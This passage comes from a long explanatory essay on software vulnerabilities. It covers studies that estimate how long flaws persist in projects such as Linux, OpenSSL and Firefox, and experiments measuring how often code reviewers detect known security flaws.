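After Carlini and colleagues published the flaw, several other teams showed that their AI-assisted tools could find it too. tosanjay's *FFmpeg H.264 decoder slice_table sentinel collision* suggests how much harder the original search was. He tried to find the flaw in the compiled program, without using the source code. He mentioned H.264 and integer overflows in his instructions, so the tool had both the area to search and the kind of mistake to look for. The first attempt still failed to connect the counter, the table and the placeholder, so he made the tool's rules more detailed and tried again.

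The second attempt identified the collision but rated it only plausible and unverified. The tool gave the same rating to two other suspicions, even though it had described one as probably safe and the other as definitely safe in its notes. It also listed 33 places in a single function where the decoder stores a number in 16 bits, most of which had nothing to do with slices. A reviewer who didn't already know the answer would have had to investigate every suspicion, and might well have given up on the one that depended on a frame with 65,536 slices.

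In her work on netfilter, Qu trained a model to flag commits that are likely to introduce vulnerabilities, and it gave McHardy's 2006 commit a risk of 72%. Such a warning might not have exposed the flaw in 2006, because it rested partly on the mistaken reading that the subtraction was gone. A developer who checked would have found the subtraction a few lines further down and probably dismissed the warning. The developer may have been right to do so if the leak depended on lines that nobody had yet written.

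## How long vulnerabilities stay in code

Cases like the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw attract attention because they are extreme, so they reveal little about how long a typical vulnerability lasts. Researchers have estimated lifetimes for thousands of vulnerabilities by tracing each fix back through the project's history. One large study, which checked its method against known cases, found an average of about four years. But these estimates cover only flaws that somebody found, which makes it harder to tell whether code becomes safer as it ages.

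### Tracing a fix back to its origin

A project's history gives the date of every commit but doesn't mark the one that created a flaw. Researchers therefore start from the fixing commit, which is easier to identify because the catalogue entry or commit message often links it to the flaw. They then use `git blame`, which reports the commit that last changed each line of a file. If the fix replaced a faulty line, the last commit to change that line before the fix may have introduced the flaw.

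The last commit to change a faulty line may not be the one that introduced the flaw. Suppose a programmer writes four faulty lines in January 2012, a colleague renames a variable in one of them in January 2018, and a fix replaces all four in January 2020. The `git blame` command dates three of the lines to 2012 and the fourth to 2018. The flaw lasted eight years, but a researcher who uses the most recent date will conclude that it lasted two.

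In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches*, Li and Paxson (2017) studied 3,094 vulnerabilities in 682 projects. They dated each vulnerability from the most recent earlier edit to the lines its fix changed, so that their figures would be a lower bound. They had to leave out the 22.8% of fixes that only added lines, since a new line has no earlier history. About 6.5% of the vulnerabilities seemed to be less than ten days old, but a manual check found that recent edits to the same code had hidden their true age. Even by these low estimates, a third of the vulnerabilities had lasted more than three years, and one in the login system Kerberos had lasted over 21.

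Li and Paxson also found almost no correlation between a vulnerability's lifetime and its severity (−0.06, where −1 would be a perfect inverse correlation). Old vulnerabilities are therefore probably not milder in general, even though the four in the previous section had fairly mild effects.

Alexopoulos and colleagues measured how far the lower bound is below the true lifetime, using 1,171 vulnerabilities whose introducing commits had already been identified, mostly by members of Ubuntu's security team working on the Linux kernel. These vulnerabilities had lasted 1,248 days on average, and Li and Paxson's method underestimated that by 347 days. They also tested an earlier tool's rule, which picks the commit that the most lines lead back to. The tool's developers had reported 96% accuracy, but the rule was right in only about 40% of the known cases.

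Alexopoulos and colleagues therefore stopped trying to name the commit and estimated only its date. They average the dates of all the suspects and give each one more weight the more lines lead back to it. In the example above, the estimate would be

(3 × 8 + 1 × 2) / 4 = 6.5 years,

which is much closer to the true eight. When a fix adds code, they also trace the lines on either side of it. On the known cases, this method overestimated the average lifetime by 117 days. It is still unreliable for any single flaw, because the errors have a standard deviation of more than 900 days. Errors in opposite directions largely cancel in a big group, so the researchers report no average for fewer than 20 vulnerabilities. With 20, they put the margin of error at 395 days either way, and with 100 at 176.

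Other studies have also had difficulty dating when a vulnerability was introduced. *The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities* (Iannone, Guadagni and colleagues) traced 3,663 vulnerabilities in 1,096 projects and found that half had lasted at least 511 days. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 376 links between a vulnerability and the commit suspected of introducing it, and found that 68% were correct. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* (Shi, Zou and colleagues) estimated the earliest and latest possible dates for each flaw. The two dates agreed for only 38% of the flaws in OpenBSD and 44% of those in Firefox. One OpenBSD fix deleted a 64-line function in which 63 lines dated from the latest release and one from 17 releases earlier. OpenBSD publishes a release every six months, so the two estimates for that flaw differ by about eight and a half years.

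### Eleven projects compared

Alexopoulos and colleagues applied their method to 5,914 vulnerabilities in 11 projects, each with at least 100 CVE entries and written mainly in C or C++. They obtained a lifetime for 5,436 of the vulnerabilities. The average lifetime was 1,501 days and the median was 1,078.

| Project | What it is | Average lifetime (days) | Median (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chromium | Browser | 758 | 585 |
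| FFmpeg | Video library | 1,092 | 846 |
| Firefox | Browser | 1,339 | 1,082 |
| Linux | Operating system kernel | 1,733 | 1,364 |
| Qemu | Simulator of computers | 1,744 | 1,554 |
| Wireshark | Analyser of network traffic | 1,834 | 1,475 |
| Apache httpd | Web server | 1,900 | 1,576 |
| Postgres | Database | 2,337 | 2,140 |
| OpenSSL | Encryption library | 2,602 | 2,509 |
| PHP | Programming language | 2,872 | 2,676 |
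| Tcpdump | Analyser of network traffic | 3,169 | 3,236 |

Linux, Firefox and Chromium accounted for 77% of the vulnerabilities, so they largely determine the overall average. If each project counts equally, the average rises to 1,943 days, more than five years. Heartbleed lasted 826 days, less than a third of the average for OpenSSL.

A project whose vulnerabilities are short-lived can still have many of them. Shi and colleagues studied 263 vulnerabilities in OpenBSD and 1,630 in Firefox. Using the latest possible date of introduction, they found a median lifetime of 477 days in OpenBSD and 308 in Firefox. Yet Firefox had almost ten times as many known vulnerabilities per line of code. Many more people use Firefox and search it for flaws, which would shorten lifetimes and raise the count. Lifetimes also depend on the age of the code, since a flaw can't be older than the project. For this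 reason, Alexopoulos and colleagues advise against ranking projects by lifetime.

Slow patching after disclosure explains little of these lifetimes. For most of the vulnerabilities Shi and colleagues studied, the patch came out at the same time as the public announcement.

### What a constant rate of discovery means

The lifetimes in the pooled data closely follow an exponential curve, the same curve that describes radioactive decay. On this curve, the share of flaws still in the code after t days is

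e^(−t / 1,501).

The half-life, the time at which this share reaches one half, is 1,501 × ln 2, or about 1,040 days. After ten years, or 3,652 days, the share is e^(−3,652 / 1,501), so roughly 9% of the flaws remain. This is close to the recorded data, in which a tenth of the lifetimes were longer than 3,520 days. The fit becomes poor beyond about 5,000 days, partly because much of the code is not that old.

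An exponential curve means that every surviving flaw has the same chance of being fixed in the coming year, whatever its age. Here that chance is about 22%. Of 1,000 flaws, 784 would remain after one year, 615 after two and 88 after ten. A nine-year-old flaw would be no harder to find than a new one. Alexopoulos and colleagues conclude that people discover a project's vulnerabilities in random order.

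This conflicts with the earlier worked example, in which many readers found the easy flaws first and then progressed more and more slowly. The conflict may arise because the readers in that example never improved. Real projects gain new tools and new people, who may find flaws that their predecessors could not.

But the constant rate is also less certain than the good fit suggests. The median of an exponential distribution is always 69% of its average. The pooled data come close, at 72%, but no single project does. The figure is 77% in Chromium, 96% in OpenSSL and 102% in Tcpdump. Part of the good fit therefore seems to come from pooling projects with short lifetimes and projects with long ones. Within a project, very short and very long lifetimes are rarer than in an exponential distribution. The age of the code limits the longest lifetimes, and averaging the dates of several suspects probably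 removes some of the shortest.

The larger problem is that the curve leaves out flaws that nobody has found. Suppose 1,000 flaws follow the curve exactly, and the same code contains another 250 that nobody will ever find. A study of fixed vulnerabilities would include only the 1,000 and would produce the same half-life. After ten years, 338 of the 1,250 flaws would remain, which is 27% instead of the curve's 9%. The half-life is therefore the time people take to find half of the flaws they eventually find. Estimating how many others exist requires different methods.

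### Flaws that have not had time to grow old

Some flaws are missing from the data only because the study ended before anyone found them, a problem statisticians call right-censoring. If a programmer introduced a flaw in 2022 and nobody has found it by 2026, it has lasted at least four years, but its full lifetime is unknown.

Leaving these cases out makes lifetimes look too short. Suppose a researcher follows ten known bugs. Developers fix two within a year. Three others are only a year old when the study ends, so the researcher can't tell whether they last a second year. Developers fix one of the remaining five during the second year. All three fixed bugs lasted less than two years, so a researcher who counted only those would conclude that no bug lasts that long. The Kaplan-Meier method, a standard remedy, multiplies the survival rates for each period among the bugs still under observation.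 Eight of ten survived the first year and four of five the second, so the estimated share surviving two years is 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%.

Chou, Yang and colleagues used this method on the Linux kernel in *An Empirical Study of Operating Systems Errors* (2001). They ran automatic checkers over 21 versions spanning seven years and noted when each error appeared and disappeared. Of the 786 errors used to calculate lifetimes, 363 were still present in the last version. The estimated average lifetime was 1.8 years and the median 1.25. The researchers had shortened some lifetimes by reporting several hundred errors to the kernel's developers. When they counted the errors that disappeared in the version after those reports as not yet fixed, the average rose to 2.5 years.

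This design has a major advantage over studies of fixed vulnerabilities because the checkers found errors whether or not anyone had noticed them. They also searched all parts of the kernel equally. But they could detect only simple mistakes, such as using a pointer without checking that it was valid, and many of these did not affect security.

Qu published the largest recent collection in January 2026 on the blog of Pebblebed, an investment firm. It contains 125,183 records of bugs in the Linux kernel, with an average lifetime of 2.1 years and a median of 0.7. These are bugs of all kinds, and only 158 of the records have a CVE number. Alexopoulos and colleagues found an average lifetime of 4.7 years for kernel vulnerabilities, or 3.6 years among those whose origin was already known. Vulnerabilities may last longer because they don't disturb users as ordinary bugs do, but the two collections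 also differ in other ways.

Qu did not need to guess where bugs came from. Kernel developers often add a line beginning "Fixes:" to a commit, which names the commit that caused the problem. Only about 28% of the commits that mention a fix have this tag, however, and the bugs without it may be different. Sorted by the year in which the bug entered the kernel, the results seem to show enormous progress:

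| Year introduced | 2010 | 2014 | 2018 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of bugs | 1,033 | 3,991 | 11,334 | 11,090 |
| Average lifetime (years) | 9.9 | 3.9 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| Share found within a year | 0% | 31% | 54% | 69% |

Qu points out that right-censoring distorts the average lifetimes. In January 2026, a bug introduced in 2022 could have a recorded lifetime of at most about four years, while one introduced in 2010 could have a lifetime of 15 years. Qu considers the last row a fairer comparison and treats the rise from 0% to 69% as real progress.

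The 0%, which would mean that developers fixed no bug from 2010 within a year, is almost certainly a product of the tags. In February 2014, Keller (2014), in *doc*, proposed a change to the kernel's guide for contributors to explain what he called a new tag. A colleague resubmitted the text in April, still describing the tag as new, and in July Kroah-Hartman (2014), in *Documentation/SubmittingPatches*, put it forward for review as part of an update to a stable release. If a developer fixed a 2010 bug after six months, the fix would normally carry no tag, and Qu's program would not have counted it. The 2010 column therefore consists mostly of bugs that survived until developers began using tags, which also explains much of its 9.9-year average.

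So the early years lack short lifetimes and the later years lack long ones. These gaps would make developers look faster even if they had not improved. The rise from 54% in 2018 to 69% in 2022 is better evidence of improvement because both years came after the tag was established, but it is still provisional. Any bugs from 2022 that people find in the coming years will have lasted longer than a year, and about 3,100 of them would lower the share for 2022 to 54% as well.

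The records also cannot date a bug earlier than April 2005, when the kernel's Git history begins. Cook notes in *Colliding with the SHA prefix of Linux's initial Git commit* that "Fixes:" tags very often name the first commit. Many of the bugs tagged this way must be older than the date they receive. The longest lifetime in Qu's data, 20.7 years, is the longest that a record starting in April 2005 could contain.

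### Kinds of flaw, and the effect of fuzzing

Some types of flaw seem to last much longer than others. Li and Paxson found a median lifetime of 230 days for SQL injection, in which an attacker slips commands into a database query, and 781 days for buffer overflows. Alexopoulos and colleagues also found differences between types in their pooled data, but not when they looked at Linux, Chromium and Firefox separately.

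Pooling data from different projects can make one type of flaw seem slower to find than others when it isn't, an effect called Simpson's paradox. Suppose memory errors make up most of the flaws in a project where people find flaws slowly, and few of those in a project where people find them quickly. The pooled average lifetime of memory errors will then be high, even if people in each project find them as quickly as any other flaw. Violations of ordinary coding practice, such as dividing by zero, had the longest average lifetime of any category in the pooled data, at 1,761 days, but the shortest in Firefox, at 715 days.

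Some types of bug probably take longer to find than others. In Qu's collection of Linux kernel bugs, 1,188 race conditions, which are bugs that depend on the exact timing of simultaneous tasks, lasted 5.1 years on average, compared with 2.2 years for 4,931 bugs involving null pointers. Qu sorted the bugs by keywords in commit messages, so the categories are rough, but chance is unlikely to explain so large a gap. An obvious reason for it is that using a null pointer tends to crash the program immediately, whereas a race condition might cause trouble once in a million runs. Alexopoulos and colleagues conclude that all types seem equally hard to find, at least after release, but their evidence doesn't quite support this. In their much smaller collection from the same kernel, errors involving simultaneous tasks lasted 1,905 days on average and errors in checking input 1,535. That difference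 could be due to chance, or it could be real but too small to detect with the available data.

Alexopoulos and colleagues expected the spread of modern fuzzing to raise lifetimes at first, as fuzzers uncovered very old flaws, and then to lower them, as fuzzers caught new flaws soon after their introduction. Open-source developers began using such tools widely in about 2016. In Linux, however, the lifetimes of memory-related vulnerabilities, which are natural targets for fuzzers, followed the same trend as those of all other vulnerabilities between 2011 and 2020.

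One explanation is that fuzzing the same code again can find flaws that earlier fuzzing missed. A researcher who fuzzed the kernel's USB drivers reported a batch of vulnerabilities in 2017 and another in 2019, and a different team then found more with a new technique. Fuzzing these drivers uncovered two of the five longest-lived flaws in the set of known cases, both after about 13 years in the code. If each improvement in the tools exposes more old flaws, the expected drop may take a long time to appear.

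The data may also miss most of fuzzing's benefit. By the time of the study, developers had fixed more than 3,000 kernel bugs found by a single fuzzer, syzkaller. Most of these bugs never received a CVE number, in some cases because developers fixed them before the next release. Including bugs fixed that quickly would lower the average lifetime, so the absence of a visible effect is weak evidence that fuzzing achieves little. On a Chromium mailing list, a reader of the study by Alexopoulos and colleagues made the related suggestion of repeating it with all of Chrome's security bugs.

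### Why average lifetimes are rising

In the pooled data, the average lifetime of vulnerabilities, grouped by the year they were fixed, rose by about 43 days per year. The increase was clear in Linux, Chromium and the Apache web server. Four other projects also showed increases, but based on fewer cases, and the remaining four showed no trend.

Alexopoulos and colleagues favour the view that developers create vulnerabilities as fast as ever, and that flaws are getting older simply because the code is. A prominent kernel developer offered a more optimistic explanation in 2010, when new analysis tools were turning up very old flaws. He suggested that developers now create fewer vulnerabilities than they fix, so those left to find are mostly old. If new flaws had become scarce, Alexopoulos and colleagues argue, short lifetimes would make up a smaller share of the total and the distribution of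 lifetimes would change shape. Instead, it stayed exponential while its average grew.

Their argument is evidence against a large fall in new flaws, but it doesn't mean that anything is getting worse. Suppose a new project gains 100 flaws every year, and people always find them at the rate implied by the 1,040-day half-life. When the project is five years old, no flaw can have lasted more than five years, and the flaws being fixed have an average lifetime of about 730 days. The average is 1,150 days at ten years and 1,440 at twenty. It rises by about 47 days per year between the fifth year and the twentieth, even though programmers make just as many mistakes and people find them just as well. The number of undiscovered flaws would level off at about 410.

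The similarity to the observed 43 days is partly luck, because the 11 projects differ in age and speed. But the calculation shows that ageing alone can produce a rise of this size. The same effect may explain some of the increase that Akhavani, Ousat and Kharraz found in software packages. It also helps explain why bugs fixed in 2025 had an average lifetime of 2.8 years in Qu's data, compared with 2.1 years for the whole period.

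### Does old code become safer?

Fixing a flaw makes code safer only if there are few enough flaws for each removal to matter. Rescorla (2004), in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, doubted that there were. He could not rule out from his data that people find vulnerabilities in a given piece of software at a constant rate over long periods, with the same number found each year, as if the supply never ran down. On the exponential curve, each flaw instead has a constant chance of discovery, so the number found each year falls as the flaws run out.

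Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Milk or Wine*, tested Rescorla's suggestion on OpenBSD with more precise dates. They followed the flaws already present in the May 1998 release for seven and a half years. People reported 58 in the first half of that period and 28 in the second, a statistically significant fall. Half of the flaws reported during the study were found within 2.6 years. That figure is a minimum, because it counts only from the 1998 release and leaves out flaws still undiscovered at the end. Simple exponential models did not fit the data, but a fall by about half in 3.75 years is slow on any model.

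Fewer reports could also mean that fewer people were looking. Ozment and Schechter acknowledge that they had no measure of how much time researchers spent on OpenBSD. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that in two projects, Mozilla and Apache Tomcat, the number of people committing security fixes rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes. When both fall, the number of fixes alone is not enough to tell whether fewer flaws remain or fewer people are looking for them.

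Shi and colleagues extended the OpenBSD study to 2020 and added Firefox. In both, the number of known vulnerabilities per line generally fell from one release to the next. Newly written code didn't improve in this way, so programmers were not clearly making fewer mistakes. Right-censoring exaggerates the overall decline, because by 2020 people had had two decades to find the flaws in a release from 2000 but only a year to find those in a release from 2019. The researchers raise this problem for the last few releases, but it probably affects earlier ones too, since median lifetimes are about a year and many flaws last much longer.

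Comparing old and new code within a single version avoids some of these problems. Chou and colleagues divided the files in one version of Linux into four groups by age and found that the newest group had up to twice the error rate of the oldest. Their checkers searched every file in the same way, so differences in human attention can't have produced this result directly. The difference in error rates may partly reflect what the files were for. Most of the kernel's growth came from drivers, the code that controls particular devices, and drivers had error rates up to seven times as high as the rest of the kernel.

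Alexopoulos and colleagues made a similar comparison between the ages of vulnerable lines and other lines. If people found vulnerabilities evenly throughout the code, the vulnerable lines would be as old on average as the rest. In all four projects they examined, the vulnerable lines were younger, and in Chromium the gap grew over time. They suggest that the oldest parts may be maturing to the point where few vulnerabilities remain. They think it unlikely that nobody looks for vulnerabilities there, but they also note that security researchers have traditionally concentrated on new code.

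These studies suggest that old code becomes safer slowly, and only to the extent that people keep finding and fixing its flaws. A whole project may not become safer, since its developers keep adding new code with new mistakes. Age alone is poor evidence that code is safe if few people have searched it, as with Bash's parser. Serious flaws can also remain in OpenBSD despite the decline there. The flaw in its handling of selective acknowledgements dates from about the time the first study begins and was still there when the second ended, so neither study's count could include it.

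## How many known flaws reviewers find

Records of past vulnerabilities include only flaws that someone has found, so they can't show what share of flaws a careful reader would catch. Researchers can measure that share by giving reviewers code with known flaws and counting how many they miss. In two such experiments on security, between 3% and 65% of participants noticed a given vulnerability without being told to look for one. The type of flaw and a simple instruction to look for security problems both made a large difference.

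### Fagan's inspections at IBM

The early case for reading code systematically came from IBM in 1976, when Fagan, in *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development*, described a formal inspection by a team of about four. A moderator, preferably from an unrelated project, runs it. The others are the program's designer, the programmer who wrote the code and someone who tests it. They work through these steps:

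1. Each member studies the code alone, at about 125 lines an hour, along with a list of the errors that recent inspections found most often.
2. The team meets, and a reader explains the program's logic aloud, covering every branch at least once. A meeting lasts two hours at most, because teams find fewer errors after that.
3. The moderator records each error, and the team moves on without discussing how to fix it.
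4. The programmer fixes the errors.
5. The moderator checks every fix. If more than 5% of the material has changed, the team inspects all of it again.

In Fagan's procedure, someone has to explain every line aloud and so can't skim. The Chromium engineers who opened OpenSSL's faulty file in 2013 read only the part they needed. Had they followed Fagan's procedure, they would have gone through the heartbeat function as well.

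Fagan reported that inspections had an "error detection efficiency" of 82% on a business program that Aetna, an American insurance company, wrote in 1975. Two programmers wrote its 4,439 statements, and three to five people inspected the design and then the code.

| Stage | Errors found per 1,000 statements |
|---|---|
| Inspections of the design and the code | 38 |
| Programmers' own testing and preparation for the acceptance test | 8 |
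| Acceptance test | 0 |
| First six months of use | 0 |

The inspections found 82% of the 46 errors per thousand statements that were known after six months of use. If the program contained another ten per thousand that nobody had found, the inspections would have caught 68% of the total.

For ordinary errors in a business program, the total after six months is probably close to the true number, because staff complain when a premium comes out wrong. The total is less reliable for vulnerabilities, which can go unreported for much longer. An inspection of the heartbeat code that missed only Heartbleed would have scored 100% by this method, because nobody reported the flaw for two years.

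Fagan also compared two samples of operating-system code, one that was inspected and one that programmers checked in a less formal walk-through. In later testing, the inspected sample had 38% fewer errors per thousand lines. This comparison doesn't require knowing the total number of errors, but the samples were different pieces of code, and Fagan warned that his results might not hold everywhere.

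Four people inspecting systems software at Fagan's rates would need about 59 person-hours of preparation and meetings per thousand lines. OpenSSL had 272,532 lines in March 2012, so inspecting all of it would have taken about 16,000 person-hours, or nearly nine years of work for the project's one full-time developer.

### Reading compared with testing

Basili and Selby (1985), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, avoided the problem of the unknown total by using programs whose faults they already knew. Their 74 participants were 42 advanced students and 32 professionals, who worked for NASA or a contractor and had ten years' experience on average. Four small programs contained 34 faults between them, most of which the original programmers had made. Each participant worked on three of the programs and used three methods:

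- In code reading, they worked out what each small piece of the program did, combined these into a description of the whole and compared it with the specification.
- In functional testing, they designed tests from the specification without looking at the code.
- In structural testing, they looked at the code and designed tests that would run every statement.

Each percentage in this experiment is the share of one program's known faults that were found. The programs had between six and twelve faults, so finding three would be 50% in the program with the fewest and 25% in the one with the most. Deciding which faults to count also took some judgement. One program came from a published article, and Basili and Selby left out some of its more controversial faults.

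The professionals found more faults by reading than by functional or structural testing, and found them faster. In one group of students, reading and functional testing did equally well and structural testing did worse, while in the other group the three methods' results did not differ. NASA's *A comparison of software verification techniques*, which seems to describe part of the same work, adds that reading cost the least.

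Reading did well even though the programs had no explanatory comments, which Basili and Selby considered the worst case for readers. Readers also gave the most accurate estimates of what percentage of the faults they had found. But the participants used a demanding reading method and always had a specification to compare the code with. That method would suit Heartbleed, where the standard contained the rule missing from the code, better than Shellshock, where no specification covered how Bash should treat text from an untrusted source.

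### Thirty hired reviewers

In 2013, Edmundson and colleagues applied the same idea to security in an experiment that *A security perspective on code review* (di Biase, Bruntink and Bacchelli, 2016) calls the most relevant earlier work in the field. They hired 30 developers to search a small web application by hand. It had seven known vulnerabilities, including three well-known types: SQL injection, cross-site scripting and cross-site request forgery. Cross-site scripting occurs when a site displays one visitor's text to others without making it harmless, so their browsers run any program hidden in it. Cross-site request forgery lets a hostile page make a visitor's browser send a command to another site where the visitor is logged in.

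None of the 30 reviewers found all seven flaws. *Towards Evidence-Based Assessment of Factors Contributing to the Introduction and Detection*, a dissertation that appears to cover the same experiment, concludes that the reviewers' overall effectiveness was low and varied significantly from person to person. Neither experience nor education correlated with effectiveness, but the experiment would probably have missed a weak correlation, because with only 30 people a correlation has to reach about 0.36 to be statistically significant.

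Reviewers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so some of the variation may reflect how readily people report a suspicion. A reviewer who flags every database query will catch every SQL injection, but someone then has to check the harmless queries too. A count of flaws found is hard to interpret without a count of false alarms.

### A famous flaw and an unfamiliar one

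In a 2021 experiment, Braz and colleagues tested whether developers recognise a famous type of attack more easily than an unfamiliar one. They gave each of 146 participants one of two versions of a change to a program that manages employees' holidays. Each version was about 140 lines long and failed to check one piece of input. The screen showed everything a reviewer needed to spot the missing check.

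In one version, the program pastes an employee's ID into a database command that fetches the record with that ID. An ID such as `1042` fetches one record. If an attacker sends `' or '1'='1`, the command fetches records where the ID is empty or where 1 equals 1. The second condition is always true, so every record matches. This is SQL injection, which appears in textbooks and popular jokes. As in Shellshock, the program treats a stranger's text as part of a command.

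In the other version, employees can buy extra days off, and the program calculates the price by multiplying the number of days by a rate for the employee's level and then by ten. Nothing stops an employee from entering a negative number. At a rate of 2, entering −5 days gives a price of −100, so the company owes the employee money.

The participants thought they were helping to improve code review in general. After the participants' first review, the researchers told them that the change contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and let those who had missed it look again.

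| | SQL injection | Negative number |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 80 | 66 |
| Found it in the first review | 52 (65%) | 14 (21%) |
| Found it after the warning | 13 | 7 |
| Never found it | 15 (19%) | 45 (68%) |

Braz and colleagues describe the SQL injection as seven times more likely to be found, but seven is the ratio of the odds (52 to 28 compared with 14 to 52). The probability that a participant found it was about three times as high.

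The two groups seem to have been equally careful. The researchers had also planted an ordinary bug, which 49% of the first group and 56% of the second found. That difference could easily be due to chance. The gap in how often they caught the other flaws therefore probably comes from the flaws themselves, although both have the same cause and a similar remedy. Many who caught the SQL injection said that it was common and easy to notice. Those who caught the negative number more often mentioned a habit of checking inputs. Unlike remembering a famous attack, that habit can catch a flaw the reviewer has never seen before.

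After the warning, 13 of the 28 people who had missed the SQL injection found it, but only 7 of the 52 who had missed the negative number did. These gains may overstate the warning's effect, because participants also read the code a second time, and no comparison group reread it without a warning. Eight people who never found the negative number said they had taken the ordinary bug for the vulnerability, so they had little reason to keep looking.

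Years of professional experience had no detectable effect, which was also true in the experiment with 30 hired developers. People who had reviewed code more often in the past year did better, as did those who said they thought about vulnerabilities when writing code.

### What a reminder and a checklist add

Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, tested the effect of a reminder more cleanly by randomly assigning 150 new participants to four groups before they read anything. Everyone reviewed the same 160-line change, which let people register for a website and contained two vulnerabilities. If the program failed to save a new user, it wrote the whole database command, including personal details, to a log file that other people might read. The program also scrambled passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can break quickly.

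| Group | Participants | Found the log flaw | Found the MD5 flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of security | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Told to look for security problems | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| Told, and given a 22-item checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Told, and given a 7-item checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

The paper's headline figure, that instructed reviewers were eight times more likely to find a vulnerability, is also an odds ratio. The uninstructed group found 12% of the flaws it could have found, and the other three groups together found 54%, a rate four and a half times as high.

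In the instruction, the researchers said only that they were interested in security and explained what a vulnerability is. This can't have taught anyone that MD5 is unsafe, so many uninstructed reviewers must have had the necessary knowledge but not used it. One wrote that they "would assume there would be some separate security assessment". The only uninstructed participant to find the log flaw worked at a bank that sent its staff warnings about sensitive information in logs.

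Developers outside the experiment seem to have similar priorities. Braz and Bacchelli (2022) interviewed 10 professional developers and surveyed 182 practitioners. Most did not immediately mention security as something they focus on in code review. People can also overlook security when writing code. *Less is More* describes a study of 40 computer science students who had to write a program that stored passwords. None of the 20 who were not told about security stored them securely, while 12 of the 20 asked for a secure solution achieved some level of security.

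The checklists' failure is more surprising, because both contained an item that pointed to each flaw and the researchers asked participants to answer every item. The shorter list left out everything irrelevant to the change, yet 22 of the 41 people who had it missed the log flaw, the same number as in the group with no checklist.

The experiment was too small to rule out a useful benefit from checklists. Detection of the MD5 flaw was 7 percentage points higher with the shorter list than with the instruction alone, with a margin of error from about 13 points lower to 28 points higher. The list's design may also matter. Participants could answer each question "yes", "no" or "irrelevant" after a quick glance. The experiment did not test a checklist like Wheeler's, which requires reviewers to point to the line that checks each untrusted input.

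According to Braz and colleagues, Edmundson's team concluded that manual review could be too expensive to be practical, because finding a vulnerability takes several reviewers. The detection rates from 2022 give an idea of how many. If reviewers like these work separately, the escape formula from the discussion of Linus's law gives the chance that all of them miss a flaw:

| Reviewers | All miss the log flaw | All miss the MD5 flaw |
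|---|---|---|
| Ten with no instruction | 74% | 9% |
| Three told to look for security problems | 15% | 6% |

On these figures, three people who know what to look for do better than ten who don't. The 74% chance that all ten miss the log flaw is very uncertain, because it depends on a single person out of 33 having found it without instruction. If three had found it, the chance would be 39%, still much higher than the 15% for the three who know what to look for.

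### What reviewers catch in real projects

Experiments can measure detection rates, but they can't show what reviewers do in their own projects, so researchers have also studied the comments reviewers leave. Di Biase and colleagues read 1,155 randomly chosen comments by Chromium reviewers from 2014 and found 11 that raised a confirmed security concern. This proportion isn't a detection rate, since most of the changes under review probably had no vulnerability to find.

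To see which flaws reviewers catch, they then searched a much larger set of comments for security-related words and identified 71 genuine concerns. For comparison, they traced 114 catalogued security bugs back to the reviews that had let them through. These are some of the types they found:

| Type of flaw | Caught in review | Missed in review |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting in the browser | 15 | 12 |
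| Misuse of memory and pointers in C++ | 8 | 33 |
| Buffer overruns | 6 | 18 |
| Command injection | 0 | 7 |

The researchers collected the two columns in different ways, so the figures don't show that reviewers catch 15 of every 27 cross-site scripting flaws. Comparing the types of flaw is safer, and reviewers seem to have had much more trouble with memory errors than with cross-site scripting. This surprised di Biase and colleagues, who thought that a reviewer could check for memory errors by looking at the changed code and a little of the code around it. They suggest that reviewers are more alert to browser-specific dangers than to those of the programming language.

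Paul and colleagues made a similar comparison for Chromium OS. From 404,878 review requests, they gathered 516 reviews that had caught a security defect and 374 that had missed one. Reviewers were better at catching flaws visible in a few lines, such as an unsafe function or a wrongly calculated buffer size, than flaws that depended on more distant code, such as using an object after another part of the program had finished with it.

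The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Many of the C++ flaws in Chromium involved memory that the program had already released. Di Biase and colleagues counted these as local problems, while Paul and colleagues put mistakes about how long an object lasts among those that require wider context. Whether a reviewer can see such a flaw locally depends on where the program releases the memory, which may be in a file the reviewer never opens. The studies still seem to disagree about ordinary buffer errors.

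Missing checks on input were also more common among the flaws that Chromium OS reviewers let through. Paul and colleagues think reviewers often have to run the code to find these flaws. Some reviewers of the holiday program didn't notice the missing check for a negative number, even though the code was short and complete.

Reviewers were more likely to miss a flaw when a change affected more directories or the review took less time. Reviewers who had done more reviews also missed more. Projects may send their most difficult changes to experienced reviewers, who may also have more reviews waiting, so this result doesn't necessarily mean that experience makes people careless. It is consistent with the experiments, in which years of experience made no detectable difference.

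Di Biase and colleagues tentatively recommend having more than two reviewers, since 39 of the 71 reviews that raised a concern had more than two. But they don't report how many reviewers the other Chromium reviews had. If a similar share of those also had more than two, the figure would not show that extra reviewers help.

Noticing a problem doesn't guarantee that anyone fixes it. Charoenwet, Thongtanunam and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Effective Secure Code Reviews*, searched 135,560 review comments from OpenSSL and the programming language PHP for coding weaknesses, meaning mistakes that could lead to a security problem. They then followed what happened to each concern:

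| What happened | Share of concerns in the two projects |
|---|---|
| The developer tried to fix it | 39–41% |
| The developer acknowledged it without fixing it in that change | 30–36% |
| Discussion cleared it up and the reviewer dropped it | 14–26% |

The acknowledged concerns include some that developers promised to address in a separate change and others that they left because they disagreed about the right solution. In 6–9% of cases, the project accepted the change while the discussion was unresolved. Not all of these weaknesses were real vulnerabilities, so the damage may be small. If reviewers notice 50 of 100 weaknesses and the project accepts 8% of those without resolving them, four get through despite being noticed, compared with 50 that nobody noticed.

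Memory and resource errors made up 4–9% of the concerns reviewers raised in the two projects, but 17–29% of the projects' known vulnerabilities. Charoenwet and colleagues conclude that reviewers may not discuss some important weaknesses enough. This is plausible, but known vulnerabilities are flaws that got past review, so the types that are hardest for reviewers to spot will be over-represented among them.

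### From small experiments to expert audits

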